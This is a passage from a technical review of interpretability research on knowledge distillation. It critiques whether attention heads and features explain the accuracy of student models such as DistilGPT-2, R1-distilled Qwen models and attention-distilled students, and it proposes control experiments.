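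The BERT pair fits the theory less well, although the layers copied from BERT to DistilBERT are known for certain. Haskins and Adams matched BERT's number detector, L4H2, with DistilBERT's L1H9, and its number mover, L4H0, with L0H0. The student's copies of those two teacher heads would have been L2H2 and L2H0. The functions may have moved to other heads during training, or the matches may be poor. It is also possible that the teacher's L2H9 and L0H0, from which the matched student heads were initialised, already had similar patterns. DistilBERT's detector attends only to the number immediately before, while BERT's attends to all the earlier ones, and Haskins and Adams describe the heads in this pair as noisier and less specialised. Examining the teacher's L2H9 and L0H0 on the same prompts would help decide between these explanations.

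### Heads described as absent

Faumi and Sumanathilaka say that the student was initialised from every other layer of the teacher, but they don't use this when deciding which of the teacher's heads it has. They treat a head as available if its layer number is 5 or lower, and as structurally absent otherwise. By this rule, the student lacks 19 of the 26 heads in their table of the name-completion circuit, including all the name movers.

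If the student started from layers 0, 2, 4, 7, 9 and 11, then 11 of those 19 heads had copies in the untrained student. For example, the name movers L9H6 and L9H9 would have become L4H6 and L4H9. The student would have started with at least one head of every type in the table, so missing head types alone can't explain the failure on name completion. Training may have changed the copies, or removing the layers between them may have stopped them from working together.

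The layer-copying rule also affects the experiments on the teacher heads that count as available in the student. Faumi and Sumanathilaka patched seven of these in the student and found little effect on name completion. They appear to have used the teacher's layer and head numbers to locate them. In that case, five of the seven were the wrong heads. For example, the teacher's L4H11 attends to the previous token, but the student's L4H11 would have come from the teacher's L9H11. Haskins and Adams found the student's previous-token head at L2H11, where copying would put it, with an attention pattern almost identical to the teacher's. We can't tell whether the student uses L2H11 from the small effect of patching other heads.

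On the greater-than task, Faumi and Sumanathilaka patched two early heads, L0H1 and L1H5. Patching L0H1 restored 0.61 of the difference between the corrupted and the original prompts in the teacher and 0.52 in the student. For L1H5, the shares were 0.56 and 0.47. The L0H1 result is expected if heads were copied from the teacher. The L1H5 result is surprising, because the student's L1H5 would have come from the teacher's L2H5, and Haskins and Adams found no counterpart of the teacher's L1H5 in the student. The student may have relearned the function in a new place, which would be evidence of reorganisation. But patching any early head that carries information about the year might have a similar effect. The two shares in the teacher add up to more than 1, so the heads' effects must overlap, and Faumi and Sumanathilaka give no results for other early heads.

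The paper is also inconsistent about which layers it paired when comparing the models' internal vectors. The text lists the teacher's layers as 0, 2, 4, 7, 9 and 11, the same as in Hugging Face's script. But the paper's formula rounds down, which gives 6 and 8 instead of 7 and 9, and its table of intermediate predictions also uses 6 and 8. A third table, on sparse features, pairs the student's layer 0 with the teacher's layer 1. If the attention heads were compared using the list with 6 and 8, the average similarity of 0.894 includes two layers that the student probably never inherited, and the similarity between the heads and their true sources could be higher.

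They found that the student's last layer (layer 5) resembles the teacher's last layer (layer 11) much more than it resembles the teacher's layer 5. The scores were 0.790 and 0.314 on centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures from 0 to 1 how similarly two sets of vectors arrange the same inputs. They interpret this as the student compressing the teacher's computation into fewer steps. This may be right, but the student's last layer probably began as a copy of the teacher's last layer. Both layers also prepare vectors for the final prediction, so some resemblance would be likely even without compression.

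### Students that would separate the explanations

The quickest check is to compare the weights of each DistilGPT-2 layer with those of all 12 GPT-2 layers, which requires no training because both models are public. If student layer 4 is much closer to teacher layer 9 than to any other, it almost certainly came from that layer.

A second check is to build the student as it was before distillation, from six copied layers, and run the head comparisons on it. If L4H1 already has a correlation of about 0.945 with L9H1, distillation didn't create the match. Testing this student on the greater-than task would also show what training added. The student may do badly despite having the right head, because the head now receives vectors from a different sequence of layers. If so, distillation would have repaired the connections around a head that the student had already inherited.

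A student with random weights would be a useful baseline for the similarity scores. Its queries and keys would be nearly unrelated to the text, and each head would give almost equal weight to every token it can attend to. Any two heads would therefore have very similar patterns, even though neither does anything useful. The student's logit difference would be close to zero on both tasks, and ablating a head would reveal no meaningful role.

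The most informative experiment would be to train this random student with the same distillation loss and text as DistilGPT-2. If a successor head still appeared, but at an arbitrary position, then learning from the teacher's outputs would be enough to produce one, and the shared head numbers would be due to copying the teacher's layers. If no such head appeared and the student did the task some other way, the resemblance between DistilGPT-2 and GPT-2 would depend on the copied layers.

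A third student, also started from random weights but trained on ordinary text with no teacher, would show whether distillation matters at all. Counting is common in ordinary text, so a model might well develop a successor head just by learning to predict that text. Haskins and Adams matched heads only in students that Hugging Face had already trained, and Faumi and Sumanathilaka studied one of the same students, so neither study can separate the effect of the teacher's outputs from the effects of the copied layers and the training text.

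## Do attention heads explain students trained on a teacher's written reasoning?

DeepSeek's R1 students are Qwen and Llama models fine-tuned on R1's written solutions, so it makes sense to compare each student with the model it started from rather than with R1. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights but not its architecture, so researchers can directly compare head 6 of layer 36 in the student, for example, with the same head in the starting model.

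This comparison shows what training changed, but not what the student learned from the teacher, since fine-tuning on any long mathematical text might have changed the same heads. The student also may not depend on the heads that changed, and those changes may not have made it more accurate.

### Heads that focus on a few earlier sentences

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured attention between sentences instead of between tokens. Their student was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which has 48 layers of 40 heads. They chose ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and collected one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences.

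For each head, they averaged the token weights into a matrix A of attention between sentences. They then calculated how much attention each sentence j receives from sentences at least four places later, and how uneven these amounts are:

$$v_j=\operatorname{mean}_{\,i\ge j+4}A_{ij},\qquad K=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\frac{v_j-\bar v}{s}\right)^4$$

Here v̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the v_j, n is the number of sentences, and K is the kurtosis. If one sentence in 100 receives more attention than the other 99, which all receive the same amount, K is about 98. If half of the sentences receive one amount and the other half a smaller amount, K is 1. Bogdan and colleagues call the heads with the highest K receiver heads. K doesn't depend on the total amount of attention, so a receiver head might give 40% of its attention to the sentence it attends to most, or only 1%.

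Receiver heads are fairly consistent across problems, since a head's kurtosis on half of the problems had a correlation of 0.67 with its kurtosis on the other half. They attend most to sentences of planning, doubt or checking in the student's reasoning, and less to calculations.

To find out which sentences affect the answer, Bogdan and colleagues had the student continue its solution 100 times with a given sentence and 100 times without it. One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The student multiplies five digits by four and gets 20, which is wrong because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count. It then suggests converting the number to decimal instead, and from that sentence onwards it is much more likely to reach the correct answer, 19. This is good evidence about why the student got the answer right, but it comes from changing the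 text rather than the heads. Across all the solutions, the attention a sentence received from receiver heads was only weakly correlated (0.22) with its measured effect on later sentences.

Bogdan and colleagues also had the original Qwen-14B read the student's solutions. The sentences that receiver heads attended to most received 1.8 times as much attention in the student as in the original model. This suggests that training made the heads more selective, but they call the conclusion "somewhat tenuous". The 8-billion-parameter Llama student showed no such difference. The difference in Qwen might also arise because the student wrote the solutions itself, in a style unfamiliar to the original model. Having both models read textbook solutions would test this.

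The ablation experiment used 32 problems, with 16 attempts at each. For each receiver head removed, the comparison condition removed another head from the same layer.

| Heads removed (of 1,920) | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without other heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Removing 128 heads made no significant difference, whether they were receiver heads or others. Bogdan and colleagues suggest that long solutions give the student many chances to correct itself, which would be a kind of self-repair through the text. Removing 512 receiver heads lowered the student's score by 36.4 points, while removing 512 other heads lowered it by 26.8. Removing any 512 heads in those layers would therefore account for roughly three quarters of the loss. The remaining 9.6-point difference is statistically significant (p = 0.02).

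The student therefore seems to depend somewhat more on its receiver heads than on its other heads. We can't infer that these heads made the student more accurate than Qwen-14B, because the experiment didn't remove the same heads from Qwen-14B, which might depend on them just as much.

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), a paper on making a model's reasoning text harder to distil from, applies the same method to the 7B Qwen student. The student's 28 most selective heads attended to nearly the same types of sentences on mathematics problems as on general-knowledge questions (a correlation of 0.98). The pattern is evidently not limited to mathematics or to the 14B student, although this similarity doesn't show that the student needs these heads.

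### Heads that appear during training

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, compared circuits before and after training. To find a circuit, they scored every connection from a component u to a later component v:

$$\text{score}(u\to v)=(z_u-z'_u)\cdot\overline{\nabla_v L}$$

Here z_u is u's output on a normal prompt and z′_u is its output on a corrupted one. The last term is the gradient of the change in the model's output, L, with respect to v's input, averaged over a series of steps between the two prompts. The score estimates the effect of patching a connection, which avoids the need for a separate experiment on each one. Park and colleagues kept the 5,000 highest-scoring connections, then dropped those below a threshold of 0.1. They call a head emergent if it appears in the trained model's circuit but not in the baseline's.

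On problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition, the baseline's circuit had 56 heads, and the 1.5B R1 student had 32 emergent heads. Park and colleagues also fine-tuned the baseline on OpenR1-Math-220k, a large set of written reasoning, which produced 34 emergent heads. Training the baseline with GRPO instead produced 19 or 20, depending on the problems used. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each problem, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely.

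"Emergent" is a stronger word than the method justifies. A head would count as emergent if its connection score rose from 0.09 to 0.11, but not if it rose from 0.2 to 2. Some of the difference between the circuits may also come from the prompts. For the baseline, Park and colleagues put the start of a baseline answer in the normal prompt and the start of a reasoning model's answer in the corrupted one. For the student, they swapped the two. The text can affect the circuit even when the model stays the same. For the 7B student, an answer without the usual opening marker produced a more complex circuit than an answer with it.

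The baseline is also a problem. Park and colleagues list the Instruct version of Qwen2.5-Math, but that model and DeepSeek's student were both trained from the version without instruction tuning. A head could therefore differ between them because of how Qwen's developers trained the Instruct model, rather than because of distillation.

Park and colleagues tested whether the students need their emergent heads by setting the outputs of about five to ten of those heads to zero. For comparison, they did the same with heads that appear only in the baseline's circuit. The table gives accuracy in percent. AMC is an easier competition than AIME, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

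| Student | Heads removed | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| 1.5B | Emergent | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| 1.5B | Baseline only | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| 7B | None | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| 7B | Emergent | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |
| 7B | Baseline only | 53.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 83.1 |

The 1.5B student did worse on all four tests without its emergent heads, but its GPQA and AMC scores fell more without the baseline-only heads. The 7B student did better on three of the four tests without its emergent heads. AIME has 30 problems a year, so the 1.5B student's loss on AIME 2024 was one problem and the 7B student's gain was four. With so few problems, neither AIME result is very reliable.

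Setting the outputs to zero is also a crude form of ablation. In a pilot experiment on AMC, Park and colleagues instead replaced the outputs of five heads in the 1.5B student with averages. The student's score fell from about 60 to about 50, whether the heads were emergent or came from the baseline. They attribute this result to the difficulty of finding suitable texts to average over, since mathematical solutions vary widely, and they used zeros in the main experiment. The result could equally mean that the emergent heads matter no more than the baseline ones.

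Park and colleagues ran the same ablations on Qwen2.5-Math, which allows a rough check of whether the emergent heads account for the student's advantage. The next table shows the 1.5B student's score minus the baseline's under each condition. The check is rough because they may not have removed the same number of heads from both models.

| Student's lead over the baseline, in points | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC | Average |
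|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both intact | 16.7 | 21.9 | 8.9 | 27.7 | 18.8 |
| Both without emergent heads | 17.6 | 12.0 | 9.3 | 23.4 | 15.6 |
| Both without baseline-only heads | 21.7 | 18.7 | 2.3 | 18.8 | 15.4 |

Removing the emergent heads leaves most of the student's lead in place and reduces it by about as much as removing the baseline-only heads does. If the emergent heads were the main reason for the student's higher accuracy, removing them should have reduced the lead much more.

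A model can gain emergent heads without becoming more accurate. The model that Park and colleagues fine-tuned on OpenR1-Math-220k gained about as many as the R1 student, but it introduced more errors than it fixed, often because it replaced a short calculation with a long, roundabout one.

When Park and colleagues removed some of these heads, accuracy fell almost to zero on AIME 2024, AMC and MATH, a set of competition problems. But the scores they report with all heads intact (13.3%, 38.5% and 56.0%) are those of the model before fine-tuning. If they removed the heads from that model, as these scores imply, it already depended on heads that supposedly emerged during fine-tuning.

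They also strengthened heads in the untrained model, which comes closest to testing whether the heads cause the improvement. Multiplying the output of the fine-tuning heads by 1.3 raised the MATH score from 56.0% to 58.2% but lowered AIME 2024 from 13.3% to zero. Multiplying the output of a group of heads from GRPO by 1.3 raised MATH to 60.2%, and halving it raised MATH to 63.0%. Both changes lowered AIME 2024 to 3.3%. If the heads had caused the improvement, strengthening and weakening them should have had opposite effects.

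During GRPO, the number of new heads rose and fell with the reward. Park and colleagues interpret this as a search that adds heads and discards those that don't help. But every training step changes both the heads and the reward, so they could move together without one causing the other.

The paper also reports that the heads that emerge in distillation are mostly in early and middle layers, while those that emerge in supervised fine-tuning are mostly in middle and late layers. But DeepSeek made its distilled models by supervised fine-tuning, so the difference must come from something else, such as the data, the amount of training or the starting model.

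### Heads that respond to difficulty

In *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe to predict how hard a mathematics problem is from the model's final vector at the last token of the prompt. They then took each head in the last layer separately and measured how far its output points in the probe's direction w. A head's score is the difference between hard problems (level 9) and easy ones (level 3):

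$$\Delta_h=\frac{w\cdot\bar z_h^{\text{hard}}-w\cdot\bar z_h^{\text{easy}}}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

where z̄_h is the head's average output. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, heads 10 to 13 had negative scores, so they responded more to easy problems, and heads 7, 8, 16 and 23 had positive ones. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the signs of heads 10 to 13 were reversed. Lee and colleagues conclude that distillation redistributed the model's perception of difficulty among its heads.

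These two models are even less closely related than Park's pair. The 7B student started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had extra training on mathematics, rather than from the general Instruct model. The reversal could come from that mathematical training, from the instruction tuning or from R1's text. Scoring the same heads in Qwen2.5-Math-7B would narrow down the cause.

The sign of a head's score can also reverse without any change in the head, because the score depends on the probe's direction for difficulty, which can differ between models. Suppose a head's output on hard problems differs from its output on easy ones by (1, −1) in both models. If the probe's direction is (0.6, 0.8) in one model and (0.8, 0.6) in the other, the scores are 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 and 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2.

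The main ablation test used the Instruct model, not the student. Lee and colleagues multiplied the output of the "easy" heads by 0.1 and that of the "hard" heads by 2, which raised the probe's predicted difficulty for level-3 problems from 2.7 to 3.8. Doing the opposite lowered it to 1.6. The test is close to circular because they had chosen the heads whose outputs point along the probe's direction, and heads in the last layer write almost directly to the vector that the probe reads.

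A second test is fairer because it used a new probe and new problems, included the student, and compared the chosen heads with random heads and with heads whose outputs were similar in size. The table shows how much each intervention changed the predicted difficulty.

| Heads changed | Instruct, towards easy | Instruct, towards hard | Student, towards easy | Student, towards hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
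| Chosen for difficulty | −0.135 | −0.045 | −0.653 | +0.379 |
| Similar output size | −0.158 | +0.064 | +0.537 | +0.833 |
| Random | −0.370 | −0.139 | −0.073 | +0.039 |

In the Instruct model, random heads lowered the prediction more than the chosen heads did, which contradicts Lee and colleagues' claim that the comparison heads had much weaker effects or effects in the wrong direction. The student's results fit the claim better, since only the chosen heads clearly moved the prediction in both intended directions, but heads with outputs of similar size raised it more than twice as much as the chosen heads did.

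Changing the chosen heads also altered how much the student wrote. When the change was meant to make problems seem harder, the student's answers were 101 tokens shorter than when heads of similar output size were changed. They were 49 tokens shorter when the change was meant to make problems seem easier. The heads probably affect the student's behaviour, but the effect doesn't follow perceived difficulty in any obvious way.

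None of these tests measured whether the student still solved the problems, and the probe results give little reason to expect that detecting difficulty explains its accuracy. On a separate set of 500 problems, predicted difficulty correlated with the true level at 0.467 in the Instruct model but only 0.246 in the student. Lee and colleagues suggest that training on reasoning compressed the information about difficulty. A student can apparently become good at hard mathematics even as its last layer separates hard problems from easy ones less clearly.

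### Comparing features instead of heads

A head study can overlook changes in the feed-forward blocks, or changes spread thinly over many heads. Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, compared the residual stream instead, where both kinds of change should show up. They used a sparse crosscoder, a tool that learns one list of features for two models at once. Each feature has an activation, which says how strongly it is present at a token, and a separate output vector for each model. If ‖d‖ is the size of a feature's vector, they score the feature by

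$$\text{NRN}=\frac{\lVert d^{\text{student}}\rVert}{\lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert d^{\text{student}}\rVert}$$

A feature scores 0.5 if its vector is the same size in both models, 0.75 if the vector is three times as large in the student as in the base model, and 1 if the feature exists only in the student. Crosscoders with 32,768 features were trained on the middle layers of the 1.5B, 7B and 14B Qwen students and their base models, using 200 million tokens of R1's reasoning and 200 million of general text.

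Most features scored about 0.5, so the student and its base model share most of what the crosscoder can detect. The features specific to the student included some for noticing a possible mistake and for checking a result. Baek and Tegmark removed features that were stronger in the student and often active on words like "Wait", "Therefore" and "Alternatively". Removing them sharply lowered the logits of these words in the student and hardly changed them in the base model.

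This shows that the student's tendency to write such words depends on the features. The contrast with the base model is weaker evidence, because the researchers selected features with larger vectors in the student, and removing a larger vector naturally has a larger effect. They also found that adjusting one feature made the student check its work repeatedly on questions as simple as "What is 5-1?", while adjusting another made its reasoning shorter and more confident.

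The features describe what changed better than the head studies do, because they identify a behaviour and show that the student's internal vectors control it. But they don't show which heads or feed-forward blocks produce those vectors. They may also represent less than their names suggest. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that many supposed reasoning features respond to a few cue words, even in text that contains no reasoning.

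The feature experiments didn't test accuracy either. Baek and Tegmark found that relations between words, such as man to woman and king to queen, formed a more regular pattern in the 14B student than in its base model, while at 1.5B the pattern was generally more regular in the base model. They think this regularity improves the larger students' performance, but that is a guess, because they compared only three sizes of model and ran no experiment that changed the structure.

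Both approaches also look inside the model for an explanation that may lie partly in the text it writes. A reasoning student uses its earlier text as input, so a useful sentence early in a solution can improve the answer even if the heads work exactly as they did before training. An easy test is to give the base model the first half of the student's solution and let it finish. If it then solves about as many problems as the student, most of the improvement comes from what the student writes rather than from how its heads process it.

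### Separating distillation from other fine-tuning

The missing control is a second student that starts from the same model and trains on the same problems for the same number of tokens, but on long text that no reasoning model wrote. Human solutions would be ideal, but few are as long as R1's, so the starting model's own attempts, joined to reach that length, could be used instead. If a head changes in both students, fine-tuning on long mathematical text is enough to explain the change. If it changes only in the student trained on R1's solutions, and does so in several training runs, distillation is the better explanation.

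Kim and colleagues built a similar control for weights. They made a series of teachers by mixing a reasoning model with a model that gives short answers:

$$\theta_{\text{teacher}}=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{reasoning}}+\lambda\,\theta_{\text{short}}$$

where θ stands for a model's weights. As λ rises from 0 to 1, the teacher's solutions get shorter, and at some point it stops writing long reasoning altogether. Three students with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters learned from three such series, using only problems that every teacher in a series had solved correctly. The students of one series therefore differed in the style of the solutions and not in the problems. Kim and colleagues also trained students on separate halves of the data, which showed how much the weights differ just because the examples do.

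The changes to the students' weights shifted most when the teacher stopped reasoning at length. Solutions also shortened most then, so the experiment generally can't separate the effects of reasoning from those of length. They can be partly separated in only one series, where solutions halved in length before the teacher stopped reasoning.

Removing a small set of directions shared by the students of reasoning teachers cut the students' use of words like "wait" to between 0.2% and 10% of its previous level. But in many cases, removing random directions of the same size reduced it nearly as much.

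The accuracy results are a reason for caution about all the head studies. In 41 of 54 student-teacher combinations, the student scored lower after training than before, and none of Kim and colleagues' changes to the weights raised the average score above where it was before training. These students are much smaller than most of DeepSeek's and trained on a few thousand solutions at most, so the result may not apply to R1 students. But it shows that a student can learn to write like a reasoning model without becoming more accurate, so heads that produce the style of reasoning could change a great deal and contribute nothing to the score.

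To test whether changed heads caused an R1 student's improvement, researchers could restore only those heads to their original weights. They would need to compare the resulting drop in performance with the drop from restoring the same number of other heads in the same layers. They could also copy the changed heads into the starting model and see whether it improves. If restoring the heads removed much of the student's gain and copying them reproduced some of it, that would be good evidence that the heads helped cause the gain.

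## Does training a student to copy attention make it more accurate?

When an accurate student attends to the same words as its teacher, the resemblance may have caused the accuracy, or something else, such as copied layers, may have caused both. Attention distillation tests this better than correlation does because researchers change the attention on purpose. They train two students that differ only in whether the loss includes a term for matching the teacher's attention patterns, then compare their accuracy. If the difference persists across repeated runs, the term caused it.

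Even if adding an attention-matching term to the loss makes the student more accurate, the attention patterns may not be the reason. The term's gradient passes through the queries and keys into every earlier layer, so it changes the student's internal vectors as well as its patterns. The term could also help by stopping the weights from drifting during training. A convincing experiment therefore needs to check that the student's attention moved towards the teacher's, and to train another student on a scrambled target, such as the teacher's patterns for a different text. If the scrambled target helps just as much, the gain doesn't depend on where the teacher attends.

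### Early results with BERT

Jiao, Yin and colleagues (2020), in *TinyBERT*, matched student layers with teacher layers at regular intervals and penalised differences between their raw attention scores:

$$L_{\text{att}}=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\text{MSE}\left(S_h^{\text{student}},\,S_h^{\text{teacher}}\right),\qquad S=\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

H is the number of heads, MSE is the mean squared error, and S contains the scores before the softmax. The student also had to match the teacher's hidden vectors and outputs. Removing the attention term lowered a four-layer student's average score on language-understanding tests by 4 to 5 points, and removing the hidden-vector term lowered it by nearly 3. Removing both lowered it by nearly 20, so when only one term was removed, the other made up for much of the loss.

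*MiniLM* (2020) matched only the last layer, but added a second term for the values:

$$L=D_{\text{KL}}\left(A^{\text{teacher}}\,\|\,A^{\text{student}}\right)+D_{\text{KL}}\left(R^{\text{teacher}}\,\|\,R^{\text{student}}\right),\qquad R=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{VV^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

Each row of R, the value relations, describes how similar one position's value vector is to the others. In the earlier "cat" example, changing the value of "the" from (1, 0) to (10, 0) did not affect the attention pattern, but it would change R. Dropping the value relations lowered the score by about one point, so the attention patterns did not contain all the useful information in the layer.

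*How to Distill your BERT* (2023) compared several such losses under the same conditions and found that attention matching worked best overall. It also varied which teacher layers supplied the student's initial weights. For students trained on outputs or hidden vectors, starting from lower layers instead of higher ones raised accuracy by up to 17.8 points on one task. The choice of layers affected attention-trained students much less. Initial weights can matter more than the loss, so a fair comparison of losses has to keep them the same.

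### GPT-2 students that learned to attend like their teacher

In *Evaluating distillation methods for data-efficient syntax learning*, Yamakoshi, Griffiths and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of inherited heads by starting every student from random weights. The teacher was the smallest GPT-2, and the students had the same architecture, so each student head had an obvious counterpart in the teacher. Earlier research had found heads that follow grammatical relations, such as that between a verb and its subject. If GPT-2's knowledge of grammar is mainly in its attention patterns, copying them should help a student learn grammar from less text.

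The students trained on between 10,000 and 5 million sentences from BabyLM, a collection that includes speech to children, film subtitles, books and Wikipedia. Some learned only to predict the next word. Others had an additional term for the teacher's output probabilities or for its attention:

$$L=L_{\text{next word}}+10\,L_{\text{logits}}\qquad\text{or}\qquad L=L_{\text{next word}}+\frac{1}{144}\sum_{l,h}\text{MSE}\left(A_{l,h}^{\text{teacher}},\,A_{l,h}^{\text{student}}\right)$$

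Here l is the layer and h is the head. Yamakoshi and colleagues chose the weights of 10 and 1 from single preliminary runs on 100,000 sentences and averaged the main results over three random seeds.

They tested grammar with pairs of sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are here" and "The keys to the cabinet is here". A student gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. One set of pairs covers subject–verb agreement. BLiMP has 67 tasks on 12 grammatical phenomena, and Zorro has simpler tasks that use vocabulary from BabyLM.

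Logit distillation made students much more accurate. With 50,000 to 100,000 sentences, students trained without a teacher scored at chance on agreement, and adding the logit term raised accuracy by more than 20 points. With 500,000 sentences, logit-trained students scored close to the teacher on the grammar tests. Students without a teacher needed at least 5 million sentences to approach that level. Some logit-trained students beat GPT-2 on Zorro, probably because their training text resembled the test more than GPT-2's did.

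Attention training made the students' attention much more like the teacher's, but it raised their grammar scores only slightly above those of students with no teacher, whatever the amount of text. With 10,000 sentences, the attention-trained students predicted text less well than those with no teacher. Using both the attention and logit terms gave about the same results as the logit term alone, although Yamakoshi and colleagues tried this only with 100,000 sentences.

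The main exception was ellipsis, where a sentence leaves out a repeated noun, as in "Ann read one old book and Sam read several". Attention-trained students did about as well on these sentences as logit-trained ones, in both BLiMP and Zorro. A student has to find the missing noun earlier in the sentence, so copying the teacher's attention might help. But one exception among 12 phenomena could also be chance, and finding it in both tests isn't independent confirmation, because both tests used the same students.

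Yamakoshi and colleagues suggest that grammatical knowledge may be spread throughout the network. This fits the results, but copying attention could also fail to help a student even if GPT-2 relies heavily on its attention patterns for grammar. A student that copies the pattern learns to attend from "are" back to "keys", but it still has to learn to encode "keys" as plural, copy that information, and use it to choose the verb. The experiment shows that the patterns are a poor substitute for the rest of the training, not that GPT-2 doesn't need them.

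The form of the loss may also have limited the benefit. Many GPT-style heads use the first token as an attention sink, and a student can greatly reduce the squared error just by matching the weight on that token. In the earlier example with Mary and John, the student's head matched the teacher's on the first token but had the weights for the two names swapped. Its squared error is only 0.0058, which is 94% lower than the 0.0922 for a head that attends equally to all five tokens, even though it gives more weight to the wrong name. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is only 75% lower, so more of that loss depends on getting the weights for the names right. Repeating the experiment with that measure, or leaving out the first token, would show whether the form of the loss matters.

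Yamakoshi and colleagues acknowledge that other ways of matching attention might work better, such as matching only some heads or learning during training which heads to pair. They tried one alternative, which compared students with an estimated distribution of the teacher's patterns, and it did no better. They tested only one teacher, one language and one kind of ability.

### Copied attention in image models

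Li, Tian and colleagues (2024) found the opposite in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers*. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and treats them as tokens. The main teacher had 24 layers with 16 attention heads each and had learned to reconstruct hidden parts of images. The student had the same architecture but started from random weights, and it learned to classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection.

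In the strictest version of the experiment, the student used the teacher's attention patterns for every image instead of computing its own, and learned everything else, including what to copy from each patch. It reached 85.1% accuracy, compared with 83.0% for a student trained normally from scratch and 85.7% for a model that started with all the teacher's weights. The patterns alone therefore recovered 2.1 of the 2.7 points gained from pre-training. When the student computed its own attention and was guided toward the teacher's only by a loss, it also reached 85.7%.

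Li and colleagues also tried giving the student worse patterns, which makes this the best-controlled experiment of its kind.

| Attention patterns the student used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Its own, learned from scratch | 83.0% |
| The pre-trained teacher's | 85.1% |
| The teacher's, after fine-tuning on the same task | 85.6% |
| The teacher's, averaged over layers | 82.7% |
| The teacher's, averaged over heads | 82.2% |
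| The teacher's, the same for every patch doing the attending | 79.9% |
| The teacher's, the same for every image | 79.7% |
| Those of an untrained teacher | 72.7% |

The student improved only when the patterns it received were made for the particular image and kept their differences between heads and layers. A loss for matching an untrained teacher also lowered accuracy, to 76.3%, so adding just any constraint on attention isn't enough to produce the benefit.

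Two models can attend in nearly the same way and still process the text quite differently. The attention-trained student's internal vectors were about as different from the fine-tuned teacher's as those of a model trained independently from scratch. Averaging the two models' predictions raised accuracy to 86.3%, which suggests that they made different mistakes.

Closer imitation didn't always make a student more accurate. A student that copied only the teacher's queries scored 85.6%, while one that copied only the keys scored 84.4%, even though the second student's attention patterns were more like the teacher's. Li and colleagues warn that their similarity measures can miss equivalent heads, because two models can divide the same overall attention among their heads differently, but ranking these two students by measured similarity would still have put the less accurate one first.

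The benefit also varied with the model and the data. Adding the attention loss raised accuracy by 0.9 points in the smallest of three model sizes, 2.7 in the middle one and 3.3 in the largest. In the smallest model, using the teacher's patterns directly was slightly worse than training from scratch (82.0% compared with 82.5%). When the teacher had pre-trained on COCO, a different image collection, copying its patterns barely helped on ImageNet (83.1%, compared with 83.0% from scratch). But a change of data doesn't always remove the benefit. On iNaturalist 2017, a collection of plants and animals, patterns from an ImageNet teacher raised accuracy from 49.7% to 69.1%. Li and colleagues report no repeated runs, which matters most for the smaller differences.

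### Gains on mathematical reasoning

Several papers since 2025 report that attention distillation also helps language models. *Teach Yourself Where to Look* (Arib, Akter and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gains. The student attempts a mathematics problem. The teacher, a frozen copy of the model the student started from, then reads the attempt along with a correct solution, and the student learns to match the teacher's next-token probabilities and attention at each step.

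The teacher can attend to the solution and the student can't, so Arib and colleagues remove those positions and rescale the rest:

$$\tilde{A}^{\text{teacher}}(i)=\frac{A^{\text{teacher}}(i)}{\sum_{j\in V}A^{\text{teacher}}(j)}$$

where V is the set of positions that the student can see. If the teacher gives 50% of its attention to the solution, 30% to the problem and 20% to the student's attempt, the target becomes 60% for the problem and 40% for the attempt. The loss compares only the last layer, averaged over all its heads, and so says nothing about individual heads.

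The table gives average accuracy on four sets of competition problems, with 12 attempts per problem. The students were Qwen3 models of three sizes.

| Training | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 28.75% | 46.80% | 47.57% |
| Next-token probabilities only | 29.04% | 42.36% | 49.45% |
| Probabilities and attention | 34.02% | 50.76% | 55.42% |

Adding the attention term raised accuracy by 5.0 to 8.4 points. The largest gain, at 4B, is partly due to a poor baseline. Training on probabilities alone left that student 4.4 points below where it started, so only 4.0 points of the gain are an improvement on the original model. The 4B student trained without the attention term also began writing much longer solutions, which grew from about 1,100 to 6,100 tokens during training. When Arib and colleagues raised the limit on answer length from 16,000 to 38,000 tokens, the gap between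 the two 4B students narrowed from 8.4 to 5.8 points, so nearly a third of the gap may have come from long answers being cut off.

The attention term seems to have prevented this deterioration, but perhaps not by teaching the student to copy the teacher's attention. Their averaged attention was already almost identical early in training, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.0055 out of a maximum of about 0.69, and the divergence fell to 0.0029 by the end. A shift this small might still matter, especially since averaging over heads can hide larger differences. But the term compares the student with a frozen copy of its original self, so it also discourages the student from changing too much. Using the frozen model's attention without showing it the solution would be an easy way to separate the two effects. If the gain remained, the solution's influence on attention would not be the reason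 for it.

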